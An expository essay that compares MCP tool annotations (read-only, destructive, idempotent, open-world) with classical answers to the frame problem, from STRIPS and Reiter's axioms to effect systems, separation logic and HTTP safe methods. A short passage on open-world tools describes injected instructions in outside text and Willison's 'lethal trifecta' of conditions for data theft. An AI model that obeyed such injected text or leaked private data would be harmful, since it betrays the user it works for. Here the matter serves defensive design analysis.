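# Read-only, destructive and other effect labels on AI agent tools as substitutes for frame axioms

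## Tools, labels and the problem of saying what does not change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file or deleting a record. Suppose a project manager asks an agent for a status report. The agent has already found that issue 12 is open, that it belongs to a colleague named Maya and that the release is due on Friday. It is about to call a tool named `list_overdue_issues`, which the tool's author has labelled read-only. The agent has to judge from the tool's name, description and label alone whether the call will change anything in the issue tracker. A tool with that name might also move the late issues to another column, or mail a reminder to everyone who is late. If it does neither, the agent can make the call without asking the manager and keep using its three facts without looking them up again.

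The read-only and destructive labels are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. A server is the program that offers tools and supplies their descriptions and labels. A host is the application that runs the model, forwards its tool calls and may ask the user first. MCP's documentation gives Claude Code, a programming assistant, as an example of a host. (MCP texts often say "client" when they mean the host.) A label is one of four optional yes-or-no annotations on a tool, which cover roughly the following: `readOnlyHint` (whether the tool leaves everything unchanged), `destructiveHint` (whether it may destroy something), `idempotentHint` (whether repeating the call is harmless) and `openWorldHint` (whether it deals with outside parties). In a post on these annotations, the MCP maintainers (2026) say the most common use is for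 confirmation prompts. A host might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. The maintainers also stress that the labels are hints, with no guarantee that they describe a tool accurately.

Skipping the prompt and keeping the old facts both depend on inferring, from a short statement of what an action does, the very many things it does not do. Researchers had trouble with this inference more than half a century ago in logic-based AI, which stores a machine's knowledge as sentences and extends it by deduction.

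### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. They could not complete the proof at first, because their premises did not rule out that the caller no longer had a telephone after looking up the number. They had to add a separate hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the book, and they saw that every further action would require more hypotheses of this kind. They called this difficulty the frame problem.

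They used the word "fluent" for a fact that can change over time, such as who has the telephone or an issue's status. Formally, a fluent is a function whose input is a situation, meaning the complete state of the world at one instant. "Issue 12 is open" is a function that returns true for some situations and false for others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has an even smaller example, with two actions and a rule for the effect of each:

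- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

An object A is red and stands in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that A is now blue and in the garden, but from the two rules it follows only that A is in the garden. Painting did make A blue. No rule, however, excludes the possibility that the move changed its colour again, and a deduction cannot use a premise that nobody has stated. Two more rules close the gap:

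- If Colour(x, c) holds before Move(x, p), it still holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) holds before Paint(x, c), it still holds afterwards.

These are frame axioms. A frame axiom is a statement that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. With the axiom about moving and colour in place, the blue paint survives the trip to the garden. (The axiom about painting and position does no work in this story. It would if the painting came last.)

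Most actions leave most things unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties, or fluents, needs almost M × N frame axioms. An issue tracker with 40 operations and 500 fluents has 20,000 pairs of an operation and a fluent. If each operation changes three fluents, 120 pairs need an effect rule and the other 19,880 need a frame axiom. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), a set of lecture slides, gives a figure about twice as high, roughly 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, perhaps because it counts one axiom to keep a true fluent true and another to keep a false one false. Its examples of actions that do not affect an object's colour include opening a door, using the phone and electing a new prime minister of Canada.

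Writing and maintaining these axioms is a bigger problem than storing them. Somebody has to think of each one and return to the list whenever the domain grows. A forty-first operation in the tracker adds another 497 frame axioms, and a new fluent adds up to 40. Labels are appealing because they can avoid this work. An operation that changes nothing needs a frame axiom for each of the 500 fluents, and the label "read-only", if it is true, replaces them all.

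### Said to change, shown to change

People assume that whatever an action is not known to change stays as it was, rather than consulting a list of 19,880 axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this default the common sense law of inertia (the inertia assumption, for short) and describes the technical frame problem as the task of expressing it in formal logic.

That turned out to be hard because classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises can add conclusions but never remove one. The inertia assumption needs conclusions that can be withdrawn. Suppose someone moves object A into a pot of paint. The axiom that moving an object preserves its colour is now wrong, and adding the exception as a separate axiom contradicts it. One could write the exception into the original axiom from the start, but one would have to anticipate the paint pot and everything else like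 it.

In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, a set of working notes, McCarthy (1980) compares two ways of handling the default. Under STRIPS, nothing changes except what is said to change, whereas under circumscription, nothing changes except what can be shown to change. This difference matters a good deal for tool labels.

STRIPS was a planning program that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built for a mobile robot. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain how it describes an action. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can apply, and two lists. The delete list names the statements that the program removes from its model of the world when it applies the action, and the add list names the statements that it puts in. Everything on neither list stays. In their worked example the model holds six statements: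 the robot is in room R1; door D1 connects R1 with R2; door D2 connects R2 with R3; BOX1 is a box; BOX1 is in R2; and connections run both ways. The action of going through D1 into R2 has this description:

- Precondition: the robot is in R1, and D1 connects R1 with R2.
- Delete list: any statement about which room the robot is in.
- Add list: the robot is in R2.

The program replaces one statement and keeps the other five, without any frame axioms. This works only as well as the lists do. For the action of pushing a box through a door, Fikes and colleagues had to remember that the robot changes rooms along with the box, so both lists have two entries. If there is a lamp on the box, the model still has the lamp in the old room after the push, because the lists don't mention it. The robot did not rely on the lists alone; a companion program, PLANEX, supervised the execution of each plan and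 checked whether the actions so far had produced the expected results.

The direct effect is the change that the action itself makes, here the new position of the box. The lamp's change of room is an indirect effect, or ramification, which follows from a direct effect through rules, constraints or other parties in the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard while a spoon is resting in the cup. The spoon moves too, but the temperature of the room and the position of the teapot stay the same, and the robot needs some way to tell these cases apart.

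McCarthy called the STRIPS convention a "rather naive" solution for this reason. In his example of blocks on a table, the convention works if every action is described by the statements on(x, y) that it makes true or false. It fails once above(x, y) is added, which is true when x is somewhere higher in the same stack as y, because moving a block also changes "above" statements that no list mentions. This can be fixed by treating "on" as primary and "above" as secondary, and working out the secondary facts again after each action. McCarthy doubted that this fix would work in larger domains, where it is often unclear which facts are primary. For example, if Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether Pat's car went too depends on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip.

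Circumscription, a technique McCarthy developed, handles "above" differently. One writes down everything one knows, including definitions and constraints as well as the effects of actions, and then accepts only as much change as those statements require. Because the definition of "above" is among them, a change in "above" can be shown even though nobody listed it. However, minimizing change can also leave an implausible outcome in place. In the Yale shooting problem, a puzzle from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that simply minimizes change finds two histories equally acceptable, because each contains one departure from inertia. In the first, the victim dies. In the second, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. It took researchers years to find formalisms that rule out the second history.

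Tool labels follow the STRIPS approach. The tool's author states what kind of change to expect, and the host or the agent assumes that everything else stays the same. If the author leaves out a change, no one can derive it from a yes-or-no flag, because the flag contains no definitions or constraints.

### What the solution takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", which seems right for domains that someone writes out by hand. The logician Ray Reiter found a short solution, which Brachman and Levesque build up in three steps.

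Take one fluent F. First collect every condition under which some action makes F true, and call the collection P. Collect every condition under which some action makes F false, and call that N. Then assume that P and N are complete, so that F never changes in any other way. Finally, provided that no action makes F both true and false at once and that different action names stand for different actions, combine the two into a single statement, the successor state axiom for F:

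F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For the tracker, the axiom would be that an issue is open after an action if and only if the action opened it, or it was open before and the action did not close it. Listing overdue issues neither opens nor closes anything, so issue 12 stays open, and no separate frame axiom is needed. The tracker needs 500 axioms of this form, one per fluent, plus one precondition axiom for each of its 40 operations and the axioms stating that actions with different names are distinct. The 19,880 frame axioms follow from them. The length of each successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

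All of this depends on the middle step. The derivation assumes that someone, in the words of Brachman and Levesque, "has written down all the effect axioms", and logic cannot check whether they have. If the tracker's listing tool also archives issues that are more than a year late, and whoever wrote the axioms did not know it, then the successor state axiom yields a valid proof that those issues are still open even after the tool has archived them.

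The slides list other conditions, and a live issue tracker meets few of them. Actions must be deterministic, and no two may happen at the same time. Only known, named actions may occur, which rules out a colleague closing issue 12 while the agent is reading. A related difficulty, the qualification problem, is that nobody can list every circumstance that would keep an action from having its usual effect. For example, the page with the telephone number may be missing from the book.

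Philosophers have raised a more basic worry about which facts should count as fluents. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, and the claim that most actions leave most things unchanged fails. The answer is to keep fridgeons off the list of fluents, but somebody has to draw up that list, and software has more realistic cases. Suppose an issue tracker records when each issue was last viewed. Listing the overdue issues then changes something only if the time of last viewing counts as a fluent.

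In a hand-written domain, the same few people choose the fluents, write down the effects and discover what they left out when a plan fails. An agent that works through MCP may use tools from several servers, written by people who have not agreed on a list of fluents. Its only information about each tool's effects is a name, a prose description and at most four yes-or-no labels written by the tool's author. Can those labels replace frame axioms?

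## What the four MCP labels say

A host gets a tool's labels by requesting the server's list of tools. Each entry in the list contains a name, a description, an input schema and any annotations the tool's author has written. The labels belong to the tool, so they are the same for every call. This matters for a tool such as `execute_sql`, an example from the specification's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). It runs any database query the agent passes to it. One query may count rows and the next may delete a table, but the tool's author has to choose labels that are true of both.

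The current version of the specification, named 2026-07-28 after its date like the others, is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next. The changelog for the current version, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), has no entry on the four labels, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, list none among the main changes. However, a server must now specify how long the host may reuse its list of tools (five minutes in the specification's example), so a host can act on labels that the server's author has since corrected.

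### Definitions and defaults

Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the official Python library, reproduces the wording from the specification's schema:

| Label | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool "does not modify its environment" | it may modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | it "may perform destructive updates to its environment" | it "performs only additive updates" | true |
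| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments "will have no additional effect on its environment" | repeating a call may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it may interact with an "open world" of external entities | its "domain of interaction is closed" | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything, and calling it again still changes nothing. `openWorldHint` applies to every tool.

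A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy something, may have further effects if called again and may deal with outside parties. The defaults give odd results for partly labelled tools. If a developer sets only `readOnlyHint: true` on `list_overdue_issues`, the tool counts as open-world, although it may never reach beyond the company's own database. `destructiveHint` also defaults to true. Under the dependency rule, that label has no meaning for a read-only tool, but a host that checked it first would warn the user about a tool that changes nothing. This may be why Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide to building MCP servers with the Nuxt web framework, recommends setting `destructiveHint: false` on read-only tools anyway.

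### Why there are four

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers added the labels in the second version of the specification, on March 26, 2025, after some argument about how useful a hint is to a host that cannot trust it. They have deliberately kept the set small. When someone proposed a `taskHint`, they put the information in a different part of the tool's definition, reasoning that it concerned how a tool runs and not what it does. The annotations also include a `title`, which is only a display name. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, a page on the official PHP library, marks it as superseded for display since June 2025. An MCP interest group is collecting use cases for further annotations, but it can only make recommendations.

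The maintainers' first question about any proposed label is what a host would do differently because of it. For the existing four they give these examples:

- `readOnlyHint: true`: skip the confirmation dialog.
- `destructiveHint: true`: show a warning before running the tool.
- `idempotentHint: true`: retry the call if it fails.
- `openWorldHint: true`: scrutinise the output for untrusted content, and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary.

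The labels are optional, and none of them describes a tool that changes something without destroying anything. Many of the tools that people would most like to be asked about before they run, such as those that send email, arguably belong in that category.

### Ten meanings

Each of the four fields can be true, false or absent, which gives 81 possible combinations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls each combination a signature and reports finding 66 of them in a census of 98,291 tools on public servers.

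Most of these differences disappear once one applies the defaults and ignores the fields that have no meaning. If a tool is read-only, only `openWorldHint` still matters, which leaves two meanings. If it is not, the other three labels each have two values, which gives eight more meanings, for a total of ten. In the table, "repeatable" means a second identical call has no further effect, and the examples follow the literal wording of the specification.

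| Meaning | Signatures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, closed world | 9 | list the overdue issues |
| Read-only, open world | 18 | search the web |
| Additive, repeatable, closed world | 2 | add a tag to an issue |
| Additive, repeatable, open world | 4 | follow a public account |
| Additive, not repeatable, closed world | 4 | comment on an issue |
| Additive, not repeatable, open world | 8 | send an email |
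| Destructive, repeatable, closed world | 4 | delete issue 12 |
| Destructive, repeatable, open world | 8 | take down a post on a public website |
| Destructive, not repeatable, closed world | 8 | delete the oldest issue |
| Destructive, not repeatable, open world | 16 | run any command on a computer with internet access |

Among the eight meanings for tools that are not read-only, the bottom row has the most signatures, because an author can set each of its four values by writing it down or by leaving it out (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). Some software does not record which the author did. Docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations* describes a library for the Rust programming language that stores each label as a plain true or false, so a `destructiveHint: true` that the author wrote looks the same as one filled in by default. The meaning is the same either way, but a host might reasonably give more weight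 to a value that somebody chose.

Ten possible meanings give a little over three bits of information per tool. An exact list of which of the issue tracker's 500 fluents an operation may change has 2^500 possible forms, which is 500 bits.

### What counts as a change

Three of the four definitions refer to the tool's "environment", which the specification does not define. Suppose `list_overdue_issues` writes a line to the tracker's access log, stores its result in a cache, uses one of the company's paid requests for the month and updates the "last viewed" date of every issue it returns. Whether the tool is read-only depends on which of these effects count as changes to its environment.

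The official C# library's documentation defines "read-only" strictly. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage" and do not create, update or delete data "in any system". By this definition, the new date, the log line and the cached result are all changes. The paid request is harder to classify, because it pays for computation but also changes the number of requests left, which is data in a system. Very few web services would meet this definition, since most log the requests they receive.

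Authors seem to apply the labels more loosely in practice. The tidyverse project's ellmer, a package for the statistical language R, includes an example tool that draws random numbers. It is marked read-only, with the code comment "does not modify any state". Strictly speaking, each draw does modify state, because it advances the random number generator, whose state R keeps in the user's workspace. Almost nobody will care, but a statistician who had fixed the generator's starting point to make a simulation reproducible would get different results if an agent drew a few numbers in the same session first.

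The July 2026 version has probably made borderline cases more common. It removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to keep data between calls now creates a record, returns an identifier for it and relies on the agent to pass the identifier back. The specification's example is a shopping basket, with a suggested expiry after 24 hours of inactivity. If viewing a basket counts as activity, a tool that only shows its contents also delays its deletion.

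All of these cases depend on the choice of fluents, which the label doesn't list. It seems sensible to read "environment" as the facts that users rely on. For a project manager with no interest in the access log, a tool that adds a line to it would then still count as read-only. But an auditor who wants to know who opened a confidential file depends on that log. The tool's author has to choose one answer for everybody, and the host receives only a yes or no.

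### Destructive, irreversible and harmful

The specification contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. Read literally, this distinction makes sending an email additive, because it creates a message and removes nothing. Paying an invoice is less clear, since it adds a transaction but also lowers a balance. A tool's developer could defend `destructiveHint: false` in either case, even though the user can't take back the email and may never recover the money.

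Other sources define "destructive" differently from the specification. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of whether anyone asks the user before a destructive tool runs, applies the word to tools whose effects outside the conversation are hard to undo. Its coding guide includes tools that delete or overwrite something, but also tools that send, publish or pay, so an email tool is destructive under the study's definition but not under the specification's. Nuxt's guide uses the word more narrowly than the specification. It explains the label with the example of deleting data and recommends `destructiveHint: false` for a tool that updates a record. The specification would make that tool destructive, since an update that replaces the title of issue 12 wipes out the old title, which is hard to describe as "only additive". A host cannot determine from `destructiveHint: false` alone which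 definition the tool's author had in mind.

How hard an action is to undo is a separate matter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and grades most of them by how reversible they are. It treats updates to tickets and customer records as reversible, even though they often overwrite something, and treats filing a report with a regulator, which only adds a document, as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, adds an intermediate class of "compensable" actions, which have no exact inverse but can be remedied well enough by a further action. Its examples are sending an email, which the sender can follow with a correction, and booking a ticket, which the traveller can cancel for a fee. A correction seems good enough for an email with a wrong date, but much less so for one that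 contains a password.

Whether an action is destructive or additive, and whether it can be reversed, does not determine whether it is harmful. Permanently deleting a spam message is destructive and irreversible but harmless. Giving a stranger access to the company's files is additive, and the owner can withdraw the permission a minute later, but by then the stranger may have copied everything. Reading an employee's medical record changes nothing, but it can violate the employee's privacy.

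If a host asks the user for confirmation only when a tool has `destructiveHint: true`, an email tool whose author followed the specification's definition literally will send without a prompt. The user will be asked before the email goes out if the host instead requires confirmation for every tool that lacks `readOnlyHint: true`.

### Repeating a call

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it is performed once or several times. Nuxt's guide gives the example of a `delete-user` tool with both `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` set to true, because deleting the same user again has no effect beyond the first deletion. The second call may well return an error, since the account no longer exists, but the tool is still idempotent because the definition concerns effects on the environment, not the tool's response.

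`idempotentHint` is most useful when a connection breaks. Suppose the agent asks the tracker to post a comment and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the comment was posted. Earlier versions of the specification let a host resume an interrupted stream of responses. The July 2026 version removed this, so the host has to send the call again as a new request. This change made the label more important, though its wording stayed the same. If the first call had already succeeded, repeating it is harmless when closing an issue but produces a duplicate when posting a comment.

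The definition doesn't cover what happens between the two calls. If a colleague reopens issue 12 after the agent has closed it, a retry closes it again and undoes the colleague's decision. The label is correct, since two calls in a row have the same effect as one, but a retry is only safe if nobody else has changed the issue between the calls. Reiter's solution requires the same condition, which a live tracker doesn't meet.

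*Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for actions that do not modify the world, which MCP calls read-only. A reader who applied that meaning to MCP's idempotent label would wrongly conclude that `delete-user` changes nothing.

### Open to what?

The specification illustrates `openWorldHint` with two easy cases. The world of a web search tool is open, and that of a memory tool, which keeps notes for the agent, is closed. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean anything outside the company's network or anything outside the local machine, depending on where the server runs. They advise treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

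The guides don't agree on a criterion for open-world tools either. Nuxt's guide uses location, so external services and the internet are open, while local or internal data is closed. The C# library uses predictability, so a tool is open-world if it can interact with an "unpredictable or dynamic set of entities". Suppose a company runs a bug tracker on its own machines but lets anybody on the internet report a bug. A tool that reads the reports is closed-world by Nuxt's criterion because the data is internal, but open-world by the C# library's because the people who write the reports are unpredictable.

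`openWorldHint: true` also covers both tools that bring in outside text and tools that send data out. Text written by a stranger may contain instructions meant to take control of the agent. The programmer Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The label can indicate the second condition, the third or both, and none of the four labels covers the first. Checking a tool's output helps with incoming text but can't stop data the tool has already sent.

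A web search tool changes nothing that the user cares about, so its author will probably label it read-only, and a host may then run it without asking. But if the agent searches for the text of an undisclosed security bug report, the search company receives that text. The specification gives a memory tool as an example of a closed-world tool, but the tool will still return a stranger's instructions if the agent earlier saved them from a web page.

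## How specifications, programming languages and the web declare effects

In the 1980s, long before MCP introduced its labels, programmers were already writing down what an operation may change. Several of their notations do this far more exactly than MCP's four yes-or-no flags can, but most of them depend on conditions that an agent's tools don't meet.

### Enrolling a student and changing nothing else

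The specification of a procedure usually has two parts: a precondition, which must hold when someone calls the procedure, and a postcondition, which will hold when it finishes. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, argued that specifications in this style run into the frame problem. Their example is `enrolInCourse`, a procedure in a university's database. A simplified version looks like this, with a prime marking values after the call:

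- Precondition: enrolled(st, c) is false for student st and course c, and c has a free place.
- Postcondition: enrolled′(st, c) is true, and size′(c) = size(c) + 1.

Suppose a programmer delivers a procedure that enrols the student, adds one to the size of the course and also erases the student's address. On a loose reading of the postcondition, which excludes only what contradicts it, the procedure is correct. Anyone who orders such a procedure has a tight reading in mind, under which it makes these two changes and no others. To express the tight reading in ordinary logic, the author of the specification has to add frame axioms:

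- enrolled′(s, d) = enrolled(s, d) for every student s and course d, except the pair st and c.
- size′(d) = size(d) for every course d other than c.
- teacher′(d) = teacher(d) for every course d.
- address′(s) = address(s) for every student s.

The list continues with a line for every other kind of fact in the database. The first two lines are easy to forget because they concern the same kinds of fact that the procedure changes. For example, enrolling one student in one course should leave all other enrolments unchanged.

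Several specification languages have a shorter way to get most of this. VDM, the Vienna Development Method, has a clause listing the variables an operation may read and those it may write. Larch has a "modifies at most" clause, and COLD, a design language from Philips, has a similar one that begins with MOD. The list of what a procedure may change is its write set, and the procedure must leave everything else unchanged. For `enrolInCourse`, the write set has two entries, "enrolled" and "size", and it replaces all the frame axioms about teachers, addresses and everything else the procedure doesn't change.

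A write set limits what a procedure may change. If the author lists "size", the procedure may change the size of a course, but the postcondition still has to specify the new value. If the author can list only whole tables, the procedure may change the size of every course, so the first two frame axioms are still needed. The lists in STRIPS are more exact because they contain particular statements.

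Meyer, in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, proposes a method that spares programmers from writing the clause. It uses a procedure's postcondition to infer what the procedure may change, and separately uses the code to calculate what it does change. Programmers could then spend their effort on more interesting properties. A commenter on the post objected that much of what should stay the same can't be expressed, because the specification has no vocabulary for things such as unrelated classes, unreachable objects and features added in later subclasses. The objection also applies to agent tools, because their authors can't name the fluents in somebody else's server.

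Write sets also make specifications hard to extend. This problem particularly concerned Borgida and colleagues in object-oriented work, where a specialised procedure inherits the specification of a general one. Suppose the university admits part-time students, who pay by the course, so enrolling one also changes the fees that student owes. The inherited write set forbids that change. The specification's author can add "fees" to the general write set, but the specification then no longer guarantees that enrolling a full-time student leaves the fees unchanged.

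### Listing the causes of each change

Borgida and colleagues proposed organising the information by fluent instead. A change axiom takes one fluent and states which procedures could have been responsible if its value has changed. If the database also has procedures for dropping and cancelling courses, the axiom for course size might be:

- If size′(c) ≠ size(c), then the call was `enrolInCourse(st, c)` or `dropCourse(st, c)` for some student st, or it was `cancelCourse(c)`.

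Changing a student's address is none of these, so it leaves every course the same size. One axiom replaces a separate frame axiom for each procedure it doesn't list. It also supports reasoning backwards, so a registrar who finds that a course has shrunk can conclude that somebody dropped or cancelled it.

A write set lists the fluents that one procedure may change, while a change axiom lists the procedures that may change one fluent. Anyone can use a write set without knowing what other procedures change. A change axiom makes a claim about every procedure in the system, including those that nobody has written yet, so it presupposes a closed system in which the author knows all the procedures. A university that controls its own database can meet this condition. In the issue tracker, "only `close_issue` and `reopen_issue` change an issue's status" stops being true when the user connects a second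 server with a `bulk_update` tool, or when a colleague opens the tracker in a browser.

Reiter, the third author of the paper, had published his successor state axioms in 1991, and change axioms are half of what goes into one. The other half consists of ordinary effect axioms. For enrolment, with do(a, s) again standing for the situation after action a, there are four premises:

1. If a = enrolInCourse(st, c), then Enrolled(st, c, do(a, s)).
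2. If a = dropCourse(st, c) or a = cancelCourse(c), then ¬Enrolled(st, c, do(a, s)).
3. If ¬Enrolled(st, c, s) and Enrolled(st, c, do(a, s)), then a = enrolInCourse(st, c).
4. If Enrolled(st, c, s) and ¬Enrolled(st, c, do(a, s)), then a = dropCourse(st, c) or a = cancelCourse(c).

Premises 1 and 2 are effect axioms, while 3 and 4 are change axioms. Provided that different action names stand for different actions, the four together are equivalent to a single successor state axiom:

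Enrolled(st, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = enrolInCourse(st, c) ∨ (Enrolled(st, c, s) ∧ a ≠ dropCourse(st, c) ∧ a ≠ cancelCourse(c))

This has the same form and the same weakness as the axiom for open issues. If the university adds a procedure that expels students and nobody revises the enrollment axiom, the logic will still imply that expelled students are enrolled in their courses.

### Effects that a compiler checks

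Knowing what code leaves unchanged is useful in a compiler, which can swap two pieces of a program or run them at the same time if they don't interfere. Two pieces interfere if one may write to memory that the other may read or write. Interference is hard to detect when a program passes procedures around as values, because the compiler can't always determine in advance which procedure a line will call.

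David Gifford and John Lucassen of MIT developed a solution, the effect system, in the mid-1980s and described it in a 1986 paper and in Lucassen and Gifford (1988), *Polymorphic Effect Systems*. An ordinary type describes the values that a procedure accepts and returns. In an effect system, the type also records what running the procedure may do to memory. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, gives each effect a sort (allocate, read or write) and an extent, the part of memory it concerns. A procedure that adds one to a counter reads and writes the counter's memory, so its type must include both effects. The programmer declares effects at certain points, and the compiler infers most of the rest and checks the declarations against the code. Later work by Talpin and Jouvelot determines types and effects automatically.

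The extent was the difficult part, for much the same reason that fluents are difficult to choose. Lucassen considered and rejected several ways of expressing it:

- Memory addresses are exact, but a program that allocates memory as it runs doesn't have fixed ones.
- Variable names are familiar to the programmer, but two names can refer to the same location and one name to many.
- Data types stay constant, but if a table is really an array underneath, code that writes to arrays may change tables too.

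He settled on regions, which are sets of writable memory locations that the language treats as units. If the tracker kept its issues in one region and its user accounts in another, the type of a procedure that closes issues could include "write issues" and omit "write accounts". The omission means that the procedure will not change the accounts, so any fact that depends only on them still holds after the call, without a separate frame axiom for each fact.

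The listed effects are only possibilities, because the compiler usually can't know which of two branches a program will take and so combines the effects of both. For the same reason, an effect system would not do much better than MCP with `execute_sql`. The agent supplies the query while the program runs, and Lucassen's effect specifications can't depend on such values, so the tool would have to declare everything that any query could do. "Polymorphic" effects help when one procedure takes another as an argument. For example, the type of a procedure that applies another procedure to every item in a list can state that its effects include the other procedure's effects.

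An effect system also derives facts that an MCP tool's author has to state separately. Code that only reads is idempotent, and so is code that only writes, although Lucassen thought such "blind writes" were rare. Code that reads and writes overlapping parts of memory generally isn't, as with the counter, and neither is code that allocates new memory, since a second run allocates a second location. The compiler can fail to recognize idempotent code. For example, a procedure that reads an issue's status before setting it to "closed" has overlapping reads and writes, so the compiler won't classify it as idempotent even though closing the issue twice does no harm. Lucassen's definition is also stricter than MCP's because it requires repeated calls to return the same value, so a `delete-user` tool that returns an error the second time would fail it.

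The compiler can settle some cases of the kind that made "environment" vague, whereas in MCP the tool's author has to judge them. Lucassen compares two procedures that each create a new memory location holding a given value. One returns the location, and the other returns only the value. Nothing outside the second procedure can reach its new location, so the rest of the program can treat the procedure as if it had created nothing.

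These guarantees cover only code written in the language. A compiler can verify that a procedure doesn't write to the accounts region, but it has to rely on someone else's description of what an outside mail service does with a message. Lucassen points out that concurrency is also a problem, because reordering two writes, even to separate locations, may expose inconsistent values to a third computation running concurrently. His later chapters handle this by making concurrent code go through controlled sections. An agent can't impose that rule on the other people using a tracker the way a language designer can impose it on every program in the language.

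### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for proving programs correct, has a rule that turns a small proof about a piece of code into as many frame axioms as anyone wants. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before code C runs, then C runs without a memory error and Q holds if it finishes. The frame rule is:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs free in R.

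The star means that P and R hold of separate parts of memory. Suppose p is the address of a cell that holds issue 12's status, and q is the address of a cell that holds the name of the person responsible. Someone proves that setting the first cell to "closed" works as it should:

{p ↦ open} [p] := closed {p ↦ closed}

Here p ↦ open means that the cell at address p contains "open". The proof doesn't mention Maya. Taking q ↦ Maya as R, the frame rule immediately gives:

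{p ↦ open ∗ q ↦ Maya} [p] := closed {p ↦ closed ∗ q ↦ Maya}

R could also describe ten thousand other issues, as long as they occupy other cells. The star matters because p and q may be the same address. If they were, and R were the assertion that the cell at q contains "open", the assignment would make R false. An ordinary "and" would allow that case, but the star excludes it by requiring separate cells.

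The side condition covers named variables, which the star does not separate in the same way. If C also executes n := n − 1, where n counts the open issues, R can't be the statement n = 40, because C would make it false.

The frame rule in separation logic is sound because precondition P must account for every existing cell that command C uses. If P omits one, the proof of {P} C {Q} fails, whereas STRIPS gives no warning of a forgotten effect. If `list_overdue_issues` also archived old issues, nobody could prove it correct from a precondition that omitted the memory holding the archive flags. But someone with access to the code has to do the proof, and it covers only the memory that the logic describes. For a typical tool, that memory doesn't include a mail server or a colleague's inbox.

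### Safe requests on the web

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, is closer to MCP because its clients deal with servers that are run by strangers and whose code they can't inspect. Every request names a method, such as GET to retrieve something, POST to submit something for processing or DELETE to remove something. The standard classifies each method as safe or unsafe and as idempotent or not.

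*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines a safe method, such as GET, as one where the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. The server may still change state on its own. Most servers log each request, and the standard still counts the request as safe even if the log fills the disk and crashes the server. A safe request can also follow an advertisement, which often charges the advertiser. The client isn't accountable for these effects because it didn't ask for them. The wording goes back at least to the 1990s; *Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces an early version with the same reasoning.

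Idempotence also concerns what the client intends. PUT and DELETE are idempotent because several identical requests have the same intended effect as one, though the server may log each separately or keep a history of revisions. A client can therefore repeat them when a connection fails, which is also the main use of MCP's `idempotentHint`. The standard forbids a proxy, a program that relays requests, from automatically retrying a non-idempotent request.

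In a discussion of the standard's wording, Baker (2013) argued that people would keep misunderstanding these terms until they saw that both describe only the request message, regardless of how a server implements it. This makes "safe" useful for deciding whether to send a request without asking, but much less useful for deciding which old facts still hold. The project manager's agent could send a GET request for the overdue issues without asking, and the tracker might still update the date on which someone last viewed each issue. The web has separate rules for when a program may reuse a stored response, and they don't treat a page as current just because everyone's requests were safe.

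HTTP also differs from MCP in who decides the classification. A website's author chooses a method for each action but doesn't define what the method means. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists whether each method is safe and whether it is idempotent, but has no column for "destructive". Adding a method requires a review by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the standard. As of June 2022, the registry had 39 named methods, of which 8 were safe and 35 idempotent.

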